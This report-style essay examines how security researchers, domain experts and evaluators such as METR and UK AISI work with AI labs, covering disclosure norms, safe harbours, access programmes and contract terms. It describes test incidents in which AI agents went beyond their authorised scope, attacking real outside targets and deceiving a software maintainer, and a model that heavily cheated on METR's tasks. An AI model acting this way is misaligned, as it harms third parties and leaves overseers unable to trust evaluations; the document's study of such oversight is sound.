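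## Security researchers and the norms they brought with them

Long before AI labs asked for their help, security researchers had worked out with software companies how an outsider may look for flaws in a product, whom to tell and when to publish. A virologist who finds a mistake in an AI lab's test has no established procedure for telling the lab and then going public. If having its own rules helps a profession deal with labs, the effect should be visible among security researchers.

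### The rules they already had

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker first and publishes later, usually after 90 days, so the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay for such reports. Researchers also want a safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, because US law lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or get around the technical locks on copyrighted material.

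These rules came out of conflicts in which companies threatened or sued academics over security research. The US Department of Justice first said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith work of this kind. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes the change as a hard-fought victory after years of advocacy.

AI labs also got the term "red teaming" through security researchers. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it from Prussian war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, to the US National Security Agency, which used red teams in the 1980s to test classified systems. Military red teams also questioned a plan's assumptions before anyone acted on it. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI labs have dropped most of this questioning, so red teamers attack finished models to find flaws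 but rarely ask whether anyone should have built them.

### What researchers asked of the labs

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that the older protections mostly did not cover people who study AI models. Several labs had bug bounties and safe harbours, but these applied to traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. The labs' terms of service prohibited much of what a safety researcher does, including jailbreaking (getting a model to produce what its safeguards should block). Studying most leading models also required an account, which the company could close without giving a reason.

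Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised existing work, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees. OpenAI, in its lawsuit with the New York Times, alleged that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking.

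"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed two commitments for AI labs. Under a legal safe harbour, a lab would promise not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to penalise their accounts. To support this second promise, the lab would either let a university or similar body approve researchers or offer an open appeals process. The lab would not decide alone whether someone had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

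More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such a safe harbour, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the exact limits remained unclear. OpenAI's change is the best evidence that organised researchers can change a lab's terms.

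The evidence for the underlying problem is more limited. Longpre et al. drew on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that this leaves out people whom the legal risk deterred altogether. These discussions show that some researchers had trouble, but not how many studies never happened.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. The following January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt, including for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. HackerOne says the safe harbour draws on recommendations that include *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others on how third parties should disclose flaws in general-purpose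 AI. HackerOne also holds that a company should not decide unilaterally whether a researcher acted in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards.

However, HackerOne's safe harbour protects research only on the systems of the company that adopts it. A jailbreak may work on several labs' models, so a researcher who wanted to test it on all of them would need a promise of protection from each lab.

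### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer now

Anthropic uses HackerOne for its security bounty but writes its own terms. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that, "in our sole determination", was a good-faith effort to follow its policy. Longpre and colleagues had criticised this kind of clause two years earlier. Anthropic also puts jailbreaks and harmful output out of scope. It gives an email address for reporting them, but a researcher who jailbreaks Claude can't tell from the policy whether the legal promise applies.

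Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to reveal nothing until it has confirmed in writing that they may. The policy itself sets no deadline for this confirmation, though it refers researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), OpenAI's 2023 bounty rules similarly kept findings confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. A fixed deadline gives a company more reason to act than a target it sets for itself, because the researcher can publish when the deadline expires.

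OpenAI left model behaviour out of that first bounty because, according to the rules TechTarget reported, safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A programmer can close a hole in a login page, but a model that gives dangerous advice may need retraining, and even then nobody can be certain that every way of asking for that advice is blocked.

By March 2026, OpenAI had a public Safety Bug Bounty that pays for reports of some safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It covers cases where an attacker's text hijacks another person's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It still excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI accepts only in private campaigns on particular harms. For its biology campaign, OpenAI chooses among applicants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many topics on a system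 it had not yet released.

Labs pay outsiders to attack a model's safeguards, but often on terms closer to contract work than to an open bug bounty. The researcher needs an invitation and may have to agree not to discuss what they find.

### Project Glasswing and who gets the model

The labs follow the profession's rules more closely when they find the flaws themselves. OpenAI has a policy of coordinated disclosure for flaws it discovers in other people's software. Anthropic took a similar approach in April 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs. The company reported flaws to the software's maintainers and, for many that were still unfixed, published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that lets anyone check later that the details have not changed.

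Anthropic decided the model was too dangerous for general release and set up a selective access programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

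In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, in more than 15 countries, without naming them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of their codebases could be catastrophic, and that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose them after working with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

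The government could also overrule the choice. A US export-control directive suspended all access to the next version, Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access to some US organisations after the government approved, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. On 6 October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a programme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for.

Project Glasswing gave its members access to the model so they could secure their own software, not to judge Anthropic's claims about it. Several members published their impressions, most of them favourable, but they relied on Anthropic for continued access.

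Everyone else had to use public evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit development (turning a known flaw into an attack). On this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI could say much less about whether Mythos Preview was better than older models at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had just paid for a huge search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program already checked with other AI tools, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. A fair test would give an older model the same code and budget, but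 outsiders couldn't run one without access to Mythos Preview.

They had also been arguing about different models. Some sceptics said Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which was nearly true of an early version, but Glasswing's members had a much stronger one. The UK's AISI, which had access to this version, found that it completed one simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed. Epoch AI had to leave this result out of its index because AISI had not published the model's average score.

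### Two testing failures in the summer of 2026

Specialists with privileged access also had problems that summer. In late July, AISI carried out 122 runs in which it asked seven models to break into simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which models acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving the person in charge of approving changes, who refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped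 the tests within about an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm.

The main gap was in the instructions. AISI had told the models which networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour, but the need for them "was not clear in advance". AISI also says that it set up some prompts wrongly, which made the task look impossible within the rules, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

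The other failure happened at Irregular, a firm that tests models for several labs. According to OpenAI, Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The fictional company they were supposed to attack also shared its name with a real internet domain. In a handful of runs, models mistook the real site for part of the exercise and broke into it.

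Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the name to human error and says the firm's usual background check had missed the real domain. Such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot among so many simulated attacks. The site had poor security, so Irregular doesn't think the break-ins reveal much about any particular model. The firm usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, which probably leaves little time to recheck the set-up.

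On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to third-party testing, including how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. OpenAI also planned to set expectations for isolation, monitoring, when to stop a test and whom to notify. Irregular is planning to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings", which suggests the labs did not always know how it was testing their models. AISI said it would tighten internet controls, add live monitoring and ask METR for an independent review.

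### Would knowing the models better have helped?

Knowing more about the model would probably not have helped much at Irregular, because a working block on internet access would have protected the real site whichever model was running. The missing knowledge was about the network and the domain name, which are ordinary matters for a security engineer.

AISI's case is different because it had assumed that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave acceptably, did not need explicit instructions against deceiving real people. Security researchers write such limits down for one another. Anthropic's bounty rules, for example, forbid researchers from deceiving its staff or exploiting a flaw further than they need to prove it exists. Giving the models similar rules might have prevented some of the harm they attempted, though AISI says some runs went wrong even when the model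 had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

It is unclear whether the labs could have warned AISI. If Anthropic or OpenAI had already seen similar behaviour in their own tests, they knew something AISI didn't, and sharing it might have changed AISI's decision about internet access. Neither AISI's nor OpenAI's public account mentions such a warning. If the labs hadn't seen similar behaviour, better communication would not have helped. Even afterwards, AISI could not be sure when the models understood that they were dealing with real people. It concluded that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within bounds.

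### Do established norms lead to better bargains?

Security researchers have some advantages that the FrontierMath mathematicians lacked. They can read a bounty's terms before doing any work. In its policy, Anthropic explains what it will use a report for, promises a reply within three business days and offers public credit. Security researchers also have an existing standard for such terms, so they can point to a particular clause that falls short of it.

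Security researchers' norms have carried over best where researchers already had leverage. Anyone can look for holes in a company's public website, and the company would rather hear about them from a friendly researcher than from a criminal. But an AI lab can close the account of someone studying its model, and nobody outside can study an unreleased model without permission. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers concentrated on Meta's Llama models and on OpenAI's models. Researchers could download Llama and test it without risking an account. OpenAI's models performed well and were available through an API, which let researchers query them from their own programs. This suggests that access matters more than professional custom.

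The two evaluators worked in the same field, with the same traditions of disclosure, but handled disclosure differently. AISI, a government body, notified GitHub, whose platform the agent had used, and published its account within about a week of discovering the problem. The affected labs were Irregular's customers, and Irregular waited until all of them had commented publicly, out of respect for their own processes.

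A fair test of the claim would compare the contracts that one lab offers to security researchers and to virologists for similar work, and the changes each group asked for and got. Neither labs nor researchers seem to have published such a comparison. Counts of the accounts labs have suspended over good-faith research, and of the findings they have kept researchers from publishing, would also help. HackerOne's safe harbour offers a more practical test, since some companies will adopt it and others won't. If researchers report more model flaws to the companies that adopt it, and publish more of what they find, the safe harbour is probably helping.

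## What interviews and fieldwork report

Bounty rules and policies show what a company has promised outsiders. To find out how the work goes in practice, researchers have interviewed testers, followed a development team for a summer and mapped who publishes with whom. They reached very few people at the leading labs, so most of their evidence comes from universities, research institutes and other companies.

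### Running an uplift study on someone else's model

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025 who had run uplift studies or were running one. They had approached 53 people, starting with researchers who had published studies and with staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and most of the others were at universities or independent research organisations. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology, with a median of 110 participants.

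The interviewees found it hard to recruit the people they most wanted to study. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, who don't share attackers' motives. Practising specialists are available but expensive. One researcher who studied AI in legal work used law students because lawyers' time cost too much. A statistically sound study can therefore still be a poor guide to how the people a lab is worried about would behave.

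Participants also differ in how well they use AI. The interviewee from the AI company expected a complete novice to get little help from a model, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. If so, a trial with beginners would understate the risk from a model that stays on the market for years. The Active Site trial lasted only weeks, so it couldn't show what six months of practice would do. Another interviewee complained that people often confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they would do a few years after a launch. A lab deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well later users would do, which a trial of current users can't measure.

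The model may also change during a study. One interviewee, who was preparing a cybersecurity study, noticed that a public model had begun refusing more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. If every participant gets an update at the same time, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some participants get it before others, the comparison becomes unreliable. The company knows when it changed the model, but the researcher may notice only that the answers look different. Unless researchers use a model they can download, they depend on the company to keep one version available until they finish.

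It is also hard to keep control groups from using AI. Someone told to use only the internet can easily open a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty afterwards so that people could admit to cheating and the researchers could exclude their data.

Even people who run uplift studies struggle to work out how labs conducted their own. One said it was often hard to tell from a lab's published account whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in detail. Of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed, nine had been published and four were under review. The interviewees did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. The true proportion of studies that never get published may well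 be higher, since people who can't publish their work are probably less willing to discuss it.

One interviewee said a contract can secure the right to publish. Paskov and colleagues add that whether researchers get such a contract can depend on their bargaining power and how much they rely on the developer. This is plausible, but they describe no negotiation in which researchers won or lost that right, so it is better read as informed opinion than as evidence of how often this happens.

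### What remains difficult among colleagues

A university project shows which problems persist without a lab's commercial interests. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 with three developers at a private American university who were building a chatbot to advise its instructors on teaching. Consultants at the university's teaching centre helped them. One of the researchers joined the team, observed 70.8 hours of work and interviewed both developers and consultants.

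The developers never had enough of the consultants' time. They first wanted recordings of real consultations, but recording might have discouraged instructors from seeking confidential help. They staged conversations with four volunteers instead, but these yielded too little material and the transcripts were messy. Next they built a program that played an instructor with a problem, and paid 18 experts by the hour to reply to it in writing. This produced more than 130 dialogues, which was still too few for training, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them. The team had no time to check the synthetic dialogues directly before training the chatbot on them.

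In three 90-minute workshops, experts also revised the developers' draft scoring criteria so that a second language model could use them to grade the chatbot. The team then asked experts to grade conversations themselves, but the task was so tedious that the developers took it over. The developers also came to doubt any criterion on which most scores were perfect, because it couldn't be used to distinguish their chatbot from a rival model. A teaching consultant might consider the same criterion essential, even if every chatbot met it.

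Each of these workarounds saved expert time, but it also gave the experts fewer chances to catch a mistake.

The experts were sometimes unsure what their task was. One struggled to remember that "the LLM was evaluating the chatbot, and we were evaluating the criteria". The developers had explained this at the start and had no reason to hide anything. The confusion illustrates what Collins calls mismatched salience. Experts said it would have helped to see the criteria beforehand, and to change the wording and see how the scores changed.

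The experts took part because they were curious about AI, were paid and trusted their university. They said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project. But one consultant who was "not worried" about the university still said of the simulated instructor, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks". The team had wanted the experts' answers for both training and evaluation, the same two uses a host on OpenAI's expert forum had mentioned. A lab can pay more than a university, but it can't easily match the trust people have in long-standing colleagues. These findings come from one team at one university, so they can't establish how many specialists would be reluctant to help a lab for this reason.

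### Who decides what counts as harm

Red teamers need a definition of harm before they can look for it. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had created or reused datasets of prompts meant to make models misbehave. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students.

The ten participants who reused a dataset usually accepted its definition of harm along with its prompts, though some noticed faults. One found that a popular set of more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of the same few, reworded. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a benchmark because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them, a question a copyright lawyer would have helped with. Participants knew they needed such help. One said that only professionals could judge whether a model's instructions for making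 poison gas were accurate. A tester who doesn't know chemistry could easily record useless instructions as dangerous. Yet none of the 22 participants reported working with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming.

One participant said their lab lost access to OpenAI's models during an evaluation because the study involved generating harmful content, which OpenAI had flagged as a breach of its terms. This account matches the suspensions that Longpre and others had described two years earlier.

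Red teamers inside companies have access to the model but often little influence. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, ten at technology companies and most of the others at universities. Eleven said that red teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said that it sometimes began just before release. By then, fixing a serious flaw required expensive changes. One tester's boss hinted that they should let the defenders, or "blue team", win. The defenders were often the system's developers. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

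Most of the companies offered no psychological support to people who spent their days reading or viewing harmful material. At one company, men who disliked reviewing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women.

The study included one outside specialist, an expert in risk and crisis management whom a government project had invited to test a chatbot. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. The list already defined what counted as a failure, so he had little opportunity to apply what he knew about crises.

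Another participant worked on a therapy chatbot with advice from psychologists, who knew their questionnaires well but not how generative AI works. Users were often confused or annoyed when a chatbot sent them the questions. The company switched to shortened versions. These may have suited users, but a shortened questionnaire doesn't necessarily measure the same thing as the original, and the psychologists were better placed than the developers to judge whether it did.

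### People who belong to both sides

Some researchers move between labs and universities and may carry knowledge that neither side would otherwise share. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, studies these researchers as part of a wider account of AI safety. The description of AI safety as a trading zone comes from this paper, which also calls it a "space between fields". Only an abstract is publicly available, and it gives no sample sizes or detailed results.

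According to the abstract, the paper has three parts. The first examines how safety experiments make speculative dangers tangible, for instance by building a small-scale version of one. The second maps collaborations and finds that people with mixed credentials connect academic and commercial institutions. The third examines how job advertisements describe candidates for work that is still poorly defined. The paper concludes that the contradictions in AI safety are productive and not a sign of immaturity or deception. The abstract gives no criterion for telling a productive contradiction from a harmful one.

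Two related sources give some of the missing numbers. Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025) announced a talk by Gil Eyal and Anna Thieser, under almost the same title, that analysed 168 job postings from the careers site 80,000 Hours. The network study seems to be the one in *What holds AI safety together*, a blog post by social science PhD students at Columbia University. The students recorded co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

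Fewer than 10 per cent of these authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but this group made up over 60 per cent of those who most often linked other researchers. Most of the group had changed jobs in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the three institutions that produced the most papers, but they were less connected to the rest of the network than the leading universities.

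The students chose the papers by hand, partly from reading lists, and asked readers to check the selection. Commenters said it left out many papers from fellowship programmes, whose mentors often come from other institutions. One estimated that adding them would bring the total to 400 or 500. The students accepted that universities might look more central than they are, because fellows may list their graduate programme as their affiliation.

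### Where the accounts agree and clash

In the interviews and at the university, whoever ran the project had usually framed the question before the specialists arrived. The teaching consultants edited criteria that developers had drafted, and the crisis expert worked from a list of terms. Anthropic's virologists had more freedom, but the company still set the thresholds. Because the same thing happened at a university, commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. Specialists' time is scarce, and asking them to correct a draft is quicker than writing one with them.

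The studies report very different levels of specialist involvement. Twelve of the 16 uplift studies had subject experts on the research team, while none of the 22 dataset researchers reported working with one on red teaming. The type of work probably explains much of this, since a laboratory trial in biology requires a biologist, while a computer scientist can download a list of harmful prompts without help. *Red teaming with faith leaders* (Lutz and Weyl, 2026) says that red teaming increasingly involves outside experts, including mental health professionals. This may be true of well-funded companies but not of PhD students.

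Accounts also differ on whether specialists benefit from knowing more about the model. The teaching consultants struggled because they knew too little about how the evaluation worked. But one of the red teamers in China said that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for flaws where the developers already expect them, and become less creative. These are different kinds of knowledge. A specialist needs to know how the test works and what the score is for, but not where the developers think the model is weak. A lab could explain the test beforehand and share the developers' views on the model's weaknesses afterwards.

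The accounts differ most sharply over power. The Columbia students describe institutions that trade knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy "without encroaching on each other's autonomy". The lab that lost access to OpenAI's models would probably dispute the claim about autonomy. A co-authorship network records only collaborations that ended in a paper, so it omits closed accounts and abandoned studies. Interviews tend to have the opposite bias. Paskov and colleagues and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues both asked about the difficulties people had met, so their results can't show how often collaborations go smoothly.

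### Who is missing

The three interview studies reached few people who could describe a frontier lab from the inside:

| Study | How the researchers found people | Interviewed | Worked at companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paskov and colleagues | 53 approached | 16 | 1 |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 76 invited | 22 | 3 |
| Ren and colleagues | Social networks and referrals | 17 | 10 |

The ten company workers in China were in fields such as e-commerce, social media and fashion. Ren and colleagues kept them anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any of their employers develops a leading model.

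Paskov and colleagues think that companies' disclosure rules, rather than a lack of interest, kept lab staff from taking part. That is likely, but people who ignore an invitation rarely explain why. In the dataset study, three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to an interview (19 per cent), compared with 19 of the other 60 (32 per cent). With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had already introduced a larger bias by searching for candidates through public datasets and papers, which excluded anyone who had only tested models in secret.

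Consistent interviews can also mislead a researcher. Paskov and colleagues noticed that their later interviews raised few new themes. This shows only that the people they could reach had similar experiences, though interview researchers often take it as a sign that they have spoken to enough people. Their interviewees also approved every quotation before publication, which protected people who had taken a risk by talking but let them remove their most revealing remarks.

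Researchers find it hard to tell which way confidentiality skews their findings, because it could be hiding blocked publications and ignored warnings, or labs that share a great deal and act on what specialists tell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pilot projects in which the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research got unusually deep access, including some unpublished documents and, in one case, an interview with a staff member. It also notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. Since nobody outside the labs can list everyone who has done this work, researchers can't draw a random sample or calculate how far their sample differs from the full group.

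None of these studies was designed to interview specialists hired by a frontier lab to judge an unreleased model. The Financial Times came closer in 2023, when it interviewed some of GPT-4's testers, but like the studies, it heard only from people willing to talk.

A lab could make a much better study possible by sending an independent researcher's survey to every specialist it paid in the past year. It would have to waive confidentiality for questions about pay, instructions and what the specialists knew when they agreed to the work. Answers to these questions wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and the response rate would show how many specialists still chose not to speak.

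## What labs settle before the work begins: contracts, access and instructions

Specialists usually sign a contract before they test an unreleased model, which is one reason interviewers have found few who will talk. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, covering who may use the assessors' results and who may discuss them. Labs also decide in advance how much of a model testers see and what to ask them to look for, and both decisions affect what the testers find.

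### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they seem to come from more than one agreement. The first two use "Supplier" for the outside party, while the third refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party". An assessor may have agreed to only some of these terms.

The first excerpt covers the "Supplier Work Product", which includes anything the assessor creates or discovers on the job. Either the assessor keeps the right to use this work for research and teaching, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. OpenAI can only license back something it holds, so under some agreements it apparently owns what the assessor finds. In both versions, the use must be non-commercial and must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without advance permission, and OpenAI must approve any publication in writing.

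The second excerpt defines confidential information broadly. It includes the Work Product, the terms of the agreement, and anything the assessor learns through the work about OpenAI's business, technology or research. The first excerpt adds unreleased models and all their outputs. Information doesn't count as confidential if it is already public, or if the assessor already had it or properly received it from someone else.

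Keeping the terms secret weakens the specialist's bargaining position. A virologist who receives an offer can't ask a colleague who signed last year what OpenAI paid or which clauses it agreed to drop, while OpenAI knows what it has agreed with everyone. Assessors can now discuss the clauses that OpenAI has published, but these don't include fees or the scope of any particular job. FrontierMath's contributors, in contrast, promised to keep only the problems secret.

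The third excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential while they remain trade secrets. A training method would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether an embarrassing test result would. The excerpt also exempts non-commercial research publications if OpenAI has approved them in writing or the results came from a publicly available version of its technology. An assessor may disclose what a law or court order requires, but none of the excerpts makes an exception for voluntarily warning a regulator.

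### An unwelcome finding, before and after release

Suppose a biologist tests an unreleased OpenAI model in March and finds that it can correct a serious error in a dangerous procedure. OpenAI's own tests missed this ability, and the company plans to release the model in May.

Under these terms, the biologist can tell OpenAI about the finding in March but can't tell anyone outside the project. The finding is confidential both as the output of an unreleased model and as Work Product. The biologist can ask for permission to publish, but the excerpts don't set a deadline for OpenAI to answer or require it to give reasons. A security researcher following the usual rules of coordinated disclosure could publish after about 90 days even if the company never replied.

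Whether the biologist can publish in May depends on which version they tested. If it was the version now on sale, the third excerpt would allow a non-commercial paper without OpenAI's approval. An assessor who had signed only the first two excerpts would still need approval, because the finding is also Work Product. But OpenAI's biology panels have used helpful-only models, which the company is unlikely to release, and a finding from one of those models would stay confidential after the launch. The biologist could try to repeat the test on the public model, but its safeguards might block the request.

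Under the two-year limit, the finding could be disclosed the March after next, unless it was a trade secret. By then it would probably be too late to matter for this model. For comparison, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, only two years before December 2026.

The contract allows OpenAI to suppress a finding, but this doesn't show that it does. OpenAI says that non-disclosure agreements let it share information assessors need, and that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It points to reports on its models that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such reviews. A check for accuracy can help the assessor, for example by catching a case where they mistook a model's refusal to answer for a lack of knowledge. But the clause doesn't limit OpenAI to confidentiality and accuracy as grounds for withholding approval.

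OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on results removes the most obvious pressure on assessors. The promise doesn't cover whether a critical assessor will get the next job or early access to the next model. Access can matter even to an evaluator such as METR, which takes no money for its evaluations. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR model access and free usage, which it also uses for research and engineering.

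### What METR could publish

METR attaches a "note on independence" to many of its evaluations, so readers can compare its terms over time. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5 left out some material after OpenAI reviewed it. Sato, a METR employee, listed the omissions on an online forum: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone.

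The checklist was a set of questions for OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. That November, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published summaries of similar assurances. OpenAI said, among other things, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. Its conclusion therefore depended partly on OpenAI's word, but readers could see which statements it relied on.

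In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gave several reasons for thinking that this had not affected its conclusions. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and intellectual property, it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review, and it could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. But it also warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

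That right could have affected METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If any of those scores were still non-public, OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion that depended on them.

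Anthropic's terms have varied by project. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the first arrangement below. METR (2026) gives the terms for Claude Opus 5.5, and in November METR (2026) reported similar terms for Claude Mythos 5.2. The last row comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

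| METR's work, 2026 | What METR had | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a risk report (May) | Unpublished supporting documents and correspondence | Could redact it or veto publication |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | The model, for 10 business days | Could review and edit; METR signed off the final text |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | The model and some internal information | Could review and edit; METR signed off the final text |
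| Pace of AI research at Anthropic (November) | Much more internal information | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

Anthropic didn't use its veto in May, even though METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that it was doing the review, so a veto would have been noticed. METR also agreed that the risk was very low and objected only to the evidence, which made this an easier test of Anthropic's restraint than a finding of high risk would have been.

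In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six evaluators would be able to publish without a company veto. But Anthropic could still redact material, and METR disclosed in November that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions.

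The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Irish business, replied in a letter of 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report, and White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The arrangement had narrowed the gap between METR and Anthropic, but members of parliament still had to trust METR on much of the evidence.

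No agreed standard exists for these terms. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that nobody has settled what evaluators working inside a lab should see, how they should report it or who should pay them. Confidentiality also limits discussion within an evaluation organization. At METR, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). A colleague who might spot a flaw in the test may not know the test is happening.

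### Access, information and time

Labs also decide what evaluators can do with a model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. Evaluators who have too little of any of these can miss a danger or overstate one.

With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Access to a helpful-only model is still black-box if they can't examine its internals. Grey-box access gives evaluators a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and may let them train the model on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and change the model's internal states.

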